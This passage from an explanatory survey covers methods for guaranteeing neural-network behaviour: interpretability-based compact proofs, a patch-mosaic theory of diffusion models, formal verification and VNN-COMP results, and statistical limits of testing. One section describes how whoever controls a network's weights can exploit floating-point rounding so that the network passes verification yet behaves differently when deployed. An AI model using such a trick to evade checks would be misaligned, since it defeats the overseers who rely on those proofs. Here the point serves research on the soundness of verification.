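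McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that all these networks share one algorithm at a more abstract level. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify any whole number below 91 from its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, only 10 gives remainders of 3 and 10. In the networks, each neuron responds only when the answer belongs to a certain group of numbers, and the groups for several frequencies overlap at the right answer. The researchers tested this on networks with one to four layers and found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as they had predicted. Their account reconciles the earlier ones but is less detailed. Because it fits both clock and pizza networks, it cannot by itself show whether a given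 network is weak on opposite pairs.

A computer can verify that the networks add correctly by running all 12,769 pairs almost instantly. This gives a worst-case guarantee without requiring any understanding of how the networks work. The harder question is whether an explanation helps when there are too many inputs to check.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible input sequences, few enough to check them all, and the average accuracy was 99.92 percent. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there would be about 6 × 10¹⁸ sequences of four.

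The networks have one attention layer and no ReLU neurons, and they all work in much the same way. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The network copies what it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

To turn this explanation into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. They proved that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights. The explanation only suggests which shortcuts to take, so a wrong explanation weakens the bound but cannot make it false. The length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation the program needs. A good explanation should therefore give a short proof and a tight bound.

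The team devised 102 proof strategies. The table gives four, with results averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Bound the parts of the network separately | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction for shared numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

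The second strategy uses the fact that attention averages its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler sequences made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the original sequence. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. The bound is still fairly tight, but it allows for about 787,000 wrong answers, while the networks gave about 13,000 on average.

Like interval arithmetic, the strategies that use less computation can combine worst cases that never occur together on any one input. For example, separate bounds may treat the last number in the sequence as 5 in one part of the network and 60 in another. The correction moves the average effect of this number from one part to the other before finding the worst case, which doubles the guaranteed accuracy. For proofs of similar length, the bounds also tended to be tighter on networks that fitted the explanation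 more closely.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier teams over how trained networks combine permutations, such as two reorderings of five objects. They could not get a useful bound on accuracy from either team's explanation. They then found structure in the weights that both teams had missed, and a proof based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. The proof ran only three times faster than checking every input, so it was mainly useful as a test of the explanation.

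### Small errors that add up

Gross and colleagues identify the accumulation of small unexplained errors as a key obstacle to shorter proofs. In their networks, the attention scores come from multiplying four tables of weights. The product has one dominant pattern, about 600 times stronger than the next, so keeping that pattern and bounding the rest weakens the guarantee only slightly. Simplifying each of the four tables before multiplying them would take even less computation, but each simplification leaves a small error, and the bound has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless.

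To see why this happens, suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each equal 0.01 or −0.01. Their sum could be as large as 100, but if the signs are random and independent, its size will typically be about 1. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the signs do not line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short reason exists. Similarly, without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 48 to 70 percent on the integration error, which was actually 3 to 5 percent.

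One response is to give up on proof and, as Gross and colleagues suggest, estimate what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies estimates of this kind, which treat quantities as independent until given an argument that they are connected.

### Image generators and patch mosaics

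A different kind of account covers larger networks, and it starts from the training data instead of the weights. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. At each step, a network estimates the score, the direction in which the image becomes more probable. For a finite set of training images yᵢ, the ideal score at the current image x has an explicit formula:

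s(x) = (1/v) Σᵢ Wᵢ(myᵢ − x)

Here v is the variance of the noise at that step and m is a factor that shrinks the training images. Each training image pulls x towards itself with a weight Wᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(−‖x − myᵢ‖²/2v), so nearer images get more weight. Suppose the squared distances to two images are 10 and 12. The nearer image has 2.7 times the weight of the other when v is 1, and 22,000 times the weight when v has fallen to 0.1. Almost all the weight therefore ends up on one image, so a perfectly trained diffusion model can only reproduce its training images.

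Real models produce new images, so they must fall short of the ideal in some systematic way. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this to two properties of convolutional networks. The first is locality, meaning that the score at each pixel depends only on a patch of nearby pixels. The second is translation equivariance, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so a pixel's position does not matter. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score under these two constraints. It has the same form as before, except that it compares the patch around each pixel with every patch of the training images, wherever it occurs, and moves the pixel's value towards those of the central pixels in the closest matches.

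Different parts of an image can then copy different training images, producing a mosaic of patches. If the training set contains one black image and one white image, and patches are 3 by 3 pixels, the possible outputs under the theory are all black-and-white images in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. There are exponentially many such images.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory image by image, giving the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and comparing the final pictures. They used two standard convolutional designs (ResNets and UNets) and four collections of small images. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, ranged from 0.89 for UNets on handwritten digits to 0.96 for ResNets on faces. The theory also reproduced mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, each pixel depends on a patch less than about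 five pixels wide, so the process cannot keep the number of legs consistent across distant parts of a garment.

The agreement depends partly on the patch size, which Kamb and Ganguli calibrated on the trained networks at each stage of generation rather than deriving it from theory. They found that it shrinks over time. They also had to adjust for image edges, which let a network partly infer a pixel's position. On faces, UNets could apparently locate every pixel, and a version of the theory without equivariance fitted them better. The formula gives only the score, so a computer must still follow it step by step to produce an image, comparing each pixel's patch with millions of training patches.

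Self-attention, which many image generators use, violates the assumption of locality because it connects distant parts of an image. On 100 images from a UNet with self-attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still well above the ideal score's 0.48. In many cases the network seemed to turn the theory's mosaic into a coherent object, for instance by separating a foreground shape from its background. Kamb and Ganguli leave a quantitative theory of this effect to future work.

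Later papers have extended the approach without closing that gap. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) applies the two assumptions to models that generate discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values. Its explanation weakens when the dataset is small and either the patches are large or there are many possible symbols, because close matches between patches become rare. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) starts from the same theory and investigates whether a few parameters could replace the full training data.

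### Why the accounts have stayed small

Researchers have extended the modular addition accounts from one layer to four and from addition to more general operations, but the tasks still have a known mathematical structure. That structure gave researchers a strong hint about what to look for, such as waves when the numbers form a circle. Nobody has a comparable description of what a language model should compute. Nanda and colleagues also said that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures were specific to small networks on one task, while larger models use many more mechanisms to solve harder problems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Work on large language models has so far traced only parts of the computation.

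AI systems could take over much of the manual analysis, but a proof would still have to account for whatever the analysis left unexplained, and the resulting errors can grow with every layer. General-purpose verifiers don't need an explanation because they compute bounds directly from the weights, but they too must keep worst-case errors from growing. The diffusion theory avoids this problem because it predicts typical outputs and proves nothing about the trained network's errors. It shows that an exact formula can describe a network of practical design quite accurately when the architecture tightly restricts what the network can learn. Today's language models depend on self-attention, which loosens those restrictions.

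## Computer proofs that cover every input in a region

Formal verification uses a computer to prove that a network satisfies a precisely stated property. The method is numerical, but the computer does arithmetic on ranges of numbers instead of single inputs, so the result is a worst-case guarantee.

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. The most common property is local robustness. Suppose a network labels a photograph "cat". The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the photograph by more than a small amount ε, and the condition is that "cat" still gets the highest score. The verifier subtracts each other score from the "cat" score and tries to prove that no difference is negative anywhere in the region.

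### Bounding and splitting

A network with two ReLUs shows how this works:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and we want to prove that y is never negative when both inputs lie between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic puts x₁ + x₂ between 0 and 2, so the first ReLU outputs between 0 and 2. It puts x₁ − x₂ between −1 and 1, so the second outputs between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second range from the first puts y between −1 and 2. This range includes negative values, so it does not prove the property.

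The verifier can now split the region according to the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ is negative or zero, the second ReLU outputs 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2. If it is positive, the second ReLU outputs x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which also lies between 0 and 2. The two cases cover every input in the region, so y is never negative there.

In the second case, the proof works because x₁ cancels. Plain interval arithmetic would miss this, since it would still subtract a range of 0 to 1 from a range of 0 to 2. Modern verifiers therefore carry formulas through the network as well as ranges, a technique called linear bound propagation. When a neuron's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output lies between two straight lines:

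αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so the second ReLU is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The first ReLU never blocks anything in this region, which gives

y ≥ x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = ½x₁ + 1½x₂ − ½

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, so y is at least −½. This bound is tighter than −1 and needed no splitting. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It can also tune the slopes α by gradient ascent to tighten the bound, which is still valid if α is chosen poorly, only looser.

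In branch and bound, the verifier computes a bound for the whole region and stops if the bound proves the property. It also searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. If neither attempt succeeds, it splits the region and repeats the procedure on each part.

The verifier's choice of what to split on matters a great deal. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ proves in two cases that y never falls below 0. Suppose the verifier instead cuts the square of possible inputs into smaller squares. The linear bound is −h/2 for the square of side h in the corner where both inputs are near 0. Six rounds of halving the sides are enough to prove that y never falls below −0.01, but no number of rounds proves that it never falls below 0. Splitting on inputs can still work well when there are only a few, but for a small colour photograph with 3,072 inputs, halving the range of every input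 just once would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces.

### Why exact verification is hard

A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Branch and bound on the neurons of a ReLU network can be both, because once each neuron is fixed as either passing or blocking its input, the remaining problem is linear. But the number of combinations can double with every neuron. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, a result that *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) credits to Katz and colleagues (2017).

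Verification is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem because a network can encode any list of true-or-false conditions. Let the inputs a, b and c stand for statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and take the condition "a or b or not c". The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the outputs add up to zero only when every condition holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could also make this sum zero without standing for true or false, so the network computes a second sum, adding a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each input. This term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Some input then makes both sums zero exactly when all the conditions can be true together, and deciding whether they can is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Verification is also no harder than such problems, because once the right pattern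 of which neurons pass their input and which block it is given, the remaining linear problem can be checked quickly.

Individual networks of this kind may still be easy. The annual verification competition VNN-COMP includes 100 of them, with up to 100 variables each, and four programs solved all 100 in 2026.

### What verifiers have proved

VNN-COMP is the best public record of what verifiers can do. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes an edition with seven competing programs, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. A benchmark is a set of related tasks, and it enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often about 100 seconds. A program gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses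 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or answers "unknown". Guessing therefore raises a program's expected score only when the guess is more than 93.75 percent likely to be right.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bound propagation and branch and bound on graphics chips. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular tasks, or 95.4 percent, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. The other 4.6 percent were timeouts, crashes or "unknown" answers, which the results do not separate. One benchmark, with 1,080 tasks on two tiny sentence classifiers, inflates the success rate. Without it, the rate is 92.3 percent. On the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved 606 of 749 tasks, or 81 percent.

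The table shows its results on seven of the 25 benchmarks.

| Network | Weights | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller with stability check | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
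| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. The program settled every task for VGG16, a convolutional network, but only 62.5 percent of those for transformers with about 1/2,000 as many weights. Attention is harder to bound than ReLU because it involves more complicated non-linear functions. The tasks also differ. Some VGG16 tasks let only a single pixel vary, while the transformer benchmark excludes images that a simple method could already verify. The percentages therefore measure performance on chosen problems and give little indication of what share of a network's ordinary inputs a verifier could certify.

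Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 edition had 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular tasks (93.8 percent). The regular track now included several benchmarks from the previous year's extended track, so this percentage does not represent a decline. Vibecheck, a verifier that two researchers created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 tasks solved and no penalties for wrong answers.

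The 2026 results also suggest that the benefit of more elaborate methods depends on the network. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 120 properties on a malware-detection benchmark, where α,β-CROWN proved 121, but only 161 on the sentence classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 418.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained this way. One of them labelled 83.5 percent of small photographs in ten classes correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify that 66.0 percent would still be labelled correctly after any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57.2 percent correctly, and 35.5 percent could be certified for changes of that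 size. Ordinary classifiers label well over 90 percent of these photographs correctly.

Verification still took a lot of computation. Of 60,000 tasks on the six networks, 2,994 remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. A wider version of the first network had a lower certified accuracy, 60.3 percent, but 14.3 percent of its tasks timed out, compared with 6.6 percent for the first. If the properties being checked in those timed-out tasks all hold, the wider network is the more robust of the two, but these results don't establish whether they do.

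### Large networks and rich properties

VGG16, with 138 million weights, is the largest network in either edition. A language model with a trillion weights is more than 7,000 times larger. Each property for VGG16 covers only small changes to one image. In another benchmark, the region covers what a robot's camera would see if it moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. A proof for such a region shows that the network is stable there, but it does not show that the robot can safely cross a room.

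The richest properties concern much smaller networks. Some benchmarks combine a controller with the equations of the system it controls, and the task is to determine whether the system stays safe when it starts from any state in a bounded range. The controllers have at most a few thousand weights and between two and six inputs. Other benchmarks cover whether predicted settings for a power grid respect physical limits, or whether a larger input always produces a larger output. In 2026, a new specification language made it possible to state properties that involve several networks, or several runs of the same one. A separate competition, which Sasaki and colleagues describe in the 2026 ARCH-COMP report on neural controllers, covers closed-loop behaviour, where the network's outputs affect its later inputs.

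Verification has become much faster on the older problems. The aircraft networks have 300 neurons each. Proofs of their properties originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN completed many of these proofs in about two seconds each.

### Can the proofs be wrong?

A counterexample can be checked easily by running the network on it, but a claimed proof is harder to check because most verifiers report only that the property holds. The organizers of VNN-COMP usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they can detect a false claim only if another program finds a counterexample.

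Some verifiers give false proofs. One 2025 benchmark had 50 tasks, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, so no correct verifier could prove any of them. CORA reported 18 as proved and NeuralSAT 12, although both are designed to be sound. The official scoring awarded points for these answers, but an alternative scoring that allowed for tiny rounding differences in the counterexamples penalized all of them.

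A similar problem affects the transformer benchmark. In 2026, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, while the next best entry reported 123. ACT's result could be a breakthrough, or it could come from a bug in the program. The benchmark's designers had removed almost all the tasks with counterexamples, and Ladner and colleagues caution that it may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

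It would be safer if each verifier output a proof that a small, separate program could check. The organizers list this as a long-term goal. Users would then have to trust only the checker, so it would matter much less whether people or AI systems had written the verifier.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

Even a correct proof is usually about an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. The network in use rounds every result, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. For example, double precision, a common 64-bit number format, cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer rounds this sum down to 2⁵³, then 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

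Careful verifiers account for their own rounding by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The resulting range always contains the exact answer, but it may not contain the deployed network's answer, because the network rounds too. For example, a verifier that computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right makes no rounding errors and returns the range from 1 to 1. If the deployed network adds the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it can output 0, which is outside that range. A verifier that used the network's order would return the range from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

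Szász and colleagues proved that this problem is general. In any environment that uses standard floating-point arithmetic with a fixed rounding rule and may add numbers in any order, there are inputs and an order of addition for which interval arithmetic gives a range that misses a possible output of the deployed computation. A bound on the exact network therefore may not hold for the deployed one. The result also applies to linear bound propagation, which reduces to interval arithmetic for a plain sum of constants.

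There is also no easy way to pick a safe order. Szász and colleagues showed that neither adding the numbers from largest to smallest nor sorting them by absolute value always produces the lowest possible result. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

The gap is usually small, but someone who controls the weights can exploit it to build a network that passes verification and behaves differently in use. Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers on such networks, and each wrongly certified some of them. The guarantee is therefore weakest for networks from untrusted sources, where users would most want it.

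For networks with moderate weights, a standard bound on rounding error covers every order of addition. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the relative rounding error of one operation. For 1,000 numbers of size 1, with each addition rounded to the nearest representable value, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁰ in double precision and 0.06 in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier could prove the property with a margin larger than the possible error. However, errors pass through later layers and the margin has to grow with them, so this approach is much less promising for deep networks that use low-precision arithmetic.

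Rounding already causes disputes in VNN-COMP. In 2025, the organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. For 2026, they required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the stated region, but still awarded points if its output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001. Such a near miss did not count against another program's proof. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 tasks, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs, and two other programs each received credit for 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, programs must have received credit for both a proof and a counterexample on at least one task.

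Rounding differences can change a language model's whole answer, as the experiment by Thinking Machines showed. A proof about the model's output would therefore have to cover every output its software might produce from the same input.

One remedy is to make the deployed computation reproducible, as Thinking Machines did by rewriting the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each layer's arithmetic. This gives a verifier one fixed computation to analyse, though it does not by itself prove anything about the outputs. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed result if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the deployed computation. A proof obtained this way applies only to that environment, so a change of chip or software may require a new one.

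Another remedy is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Adding them gives the same result in any order, as long as no total exceeds the available range. Multiplication can still require rounding, but the error has a known limit. Developers would have to convert the network to this format and then verify the converted version.

### Deciding what to prove

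Even with faster verifiers and exact arithmetic, someone would still have to choose which property to prove. Engineers can write down which manoeuvres are unsafe for an aircraft controller, but for a photograph they have to replace "looks the same to a person" with a limit on the change in each pixel. That limit leaves out many harmless changes, such as shifting the whole image slightly to one side.

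The problem is clearer with language. The sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP are meant to recognize, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence with the same meaning, converted them, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and other ways of asking the same question may fall outside it. In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier was right everywhere in 418 boxes and disproved it for 662, but a disproof does not mean that the classifier would get any real sentence wrong. The proofs also do not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

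"Harmless answer" has no agreed formal definition. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asks, what they already know and what they do next. The same statement of a medicine's lethal dose can help a nurse and endanger someone in crisis. Developers could train a second network to score answers for harm and try to prove that the score always stays low, but the guarantee would be wrong wherever the second network's scores are wrong. The proof would also have to cover every possible prompt, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

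Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want to prove claims about an AI system's effects rather than its words. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a blackout in a given year.

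This answers part of the specification problem, because we can require that the voltage in a power grid stay within limits without defining harmlessness in general. The proof also doesn't have to cover the weights of a large network. A system could let the network propose an action, try to prove that action safe, and fall back on a simple controller if the proof fails. Tegmark and Omohundro argued for a similar approach in *Provably safe systems* (2023), and added that an untrusted AI could search for the proofs, because a simple program can check them.

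Critics reply that the difficulty then lies in building an accurate world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would require models and measurements far beyond what is available. For example, proving that a newly designed molecule will hurt nobody would require an accurate model of the human body. A model of how millions of people respond to persuasion is at least as far off. Better AI may make proofs easier to find, but a proof that relies on a false premise still doesn't establish its conclusion. Supporters can use cautious models that allow for many possibilities, but if a model allows for too many, few useful actions will pass verification.

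The drone benchmark in VNN-COMP has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its world model is a neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves in two dimensions. The proofs establish that the controller is stable in this approximation. Whether it is stable on a real drone depends on how accurate the approximation is, which has to be measured. The supporters' case is therefore strongest for engineered systems that people can already model and measure well, and weakest for public chatbots.

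## What testing on sampled inputs can establish

A tester only has to run the network and recognise a failure, without a world model or bounds on every layer. Testing therefore works for networks of any size, including public chatbots. It gives a statistical guarantee whose strength depends on how many inputs the tester can run.

Suppose a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet, and a tester draws N of those inputs independently at random. The chance that the network passes every test is (1 − p)^N. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

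p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 in the 3/N bound comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. With 95 percent confidence, the failure rate is below 26 percent after ten tests without a failure, below 0.3 percent after a thousand, and below 3 in a million after a million. One failure among the N tests raises the bound to about 4.7/N.

The 95 percent confidence level means that a network whose failure rate exceeded 3/N would pass all N tests less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent only changes the 3 to 4.6, but lowering the bound on the failure rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many tests.

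### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/T failures per hour after T hours without a failure. A target often quoted for civil aircraft is 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Showing that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy or 340 years for a thousand copies running side by side.

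Two papers from 1993 made this argument about conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that the target is not absurdly strict, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They concluded that even if engineers built software this reliable, nobody would know it until the software had been in use for a very long time.

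Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* used a stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, so testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs, in which the failure rate fell roughly exponentially with each fix. For one program, it dropped from 98 percent of inputs to 0.08 percent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last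 bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even if the trend were perfectly accurate, testers would still have to wait for the rarest bugs, which take the longest to find.

Language models are easier to test on many inputs than flight software, because a developer can run many prompts at once while a flight controller receives its inputs in real time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) reports that deployed language models already process billions of queries a day, so a test with 3 billion prompts is conceivable. But at 3 billion queries a day, a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per query still means about three failures every day. If even one failure would be a disaster, the target failure rate has to be much lower, and the test needs correspondingly more prompts. A person or program also has to judge all the answers.

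### The driving calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formula to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, its developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

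That is the best case, in which the cars cause no deaths during the test. If they cause deaths at about the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test-driving to demonstrate safety with respect to deaths before selling the cars.

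Ten years later, Waymo has driven almost that distance by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. This does not complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths and uses a death rate for all American roads. Waymo's figures cover five urban areas, exclude motorways from the human comparison, and count deaths together with serious injuries. The company reports 95 percent fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. That gap is too large to be due to chance, although it depends on how well the human benchmark matches Waymo's routes. An independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026).

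Sampling is therefore adequate for moderately rare harms if a developer can collect enough experience. But most of this experience came from the public use that the evidence was supposed to justify.

### What prior evidence can add

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics provides a way to count that knowledge. Littlewood and Strigini described an observer's initial beliefs about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

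((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a

The formula is easiest to interpret when a = 1, because b then works like a number of failure-free hours that the observer credits to the system before the test starts. An observer who credits none sets b = 0, and the probability becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure then has an even chance of running for another 1,000.

Suppose a regulator wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, and the developer can test for only 1,000. The observer then has to start with b = 999,000, so the test contributes a tenth of a percent of the total and prior belief contributes the rest. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such a belief could be justified, but it needs its own evidence.

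Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the usual supporting evidence was strong enough. One kind is the developer's record. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n previous projects, and the observer began with no knowledge of how often it succeeds, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, there is still an 8 percent chance that the next system is not reliable enough. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini noted that nobody could measure how similar two pieces of software are. A developer of language models is probably no better placed, since each new model is supposed to do things that the last one could not.

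Another candidate is redundancy, where a second system catches the errors of the first. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are difficult, and that each of two networks fails on a random tenth of the difficult inputs and on nothing else. Each network then fails once in 1,000 inputs, and both fail together once in 10,000, because the same inputs are difficult for both. If their failures were independent, both would fail together only once in a million inputs. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs written by separate teams. Butler and Finelli add that testers cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates, because that would require as much testing as before.

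A formal proof is more useful. If a verifier has proved the network correct on a region that contains 99 percent of the inputs encountered in use, the overall failure rate cannot exceed 1 percent, and N tests sampled from the remaining inputs, with no failures, reduce the bound to 0.03/N. This works well for an aircraft controller with five input variables. For a chatbot, the proved region would contain a negligible share of the conversations people have.

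### When the numbers stop applying

The 3/N rule is a theorem, but it has premises, and tests of language models tend to break all of them.

The rule requires independent tests, but benchmark questions often come in groups. A reading test may ask ten questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several of them wrong. If the ten answers always succeeded or failed together, 1,000 correct answers would count as only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent.

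The same problem affects the error bars on an ordinary score. If a model answers 70 percent of 1,000 independent questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is ±2.8 points. If the questions come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, this factor is 5.5 and the margin grows to ±6.7 points.

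An analyst does not need to know ρ to correct for this. If sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average over all n questions, the clustered standard error is

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_groups (Σᵢ (sᵢ − s̄))² )

The inner sum runs over the questions in one group. Errors in the same direction add up before they are squared, so groups with correlated errors count for more. Evan Miller found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) that the clustered standard error was more than three times the naive one on some popular benchmarks.

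A comparison between two models can be more precise than either model's score, because both models usually answer the same questions. Suppose one model scores 72 percent and the other 70 percent on 1,000 independent questions. Treating the scores as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of 2 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 60 questions, and the first gets 40 of them right and the second 20, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points, and the lead is probably real.

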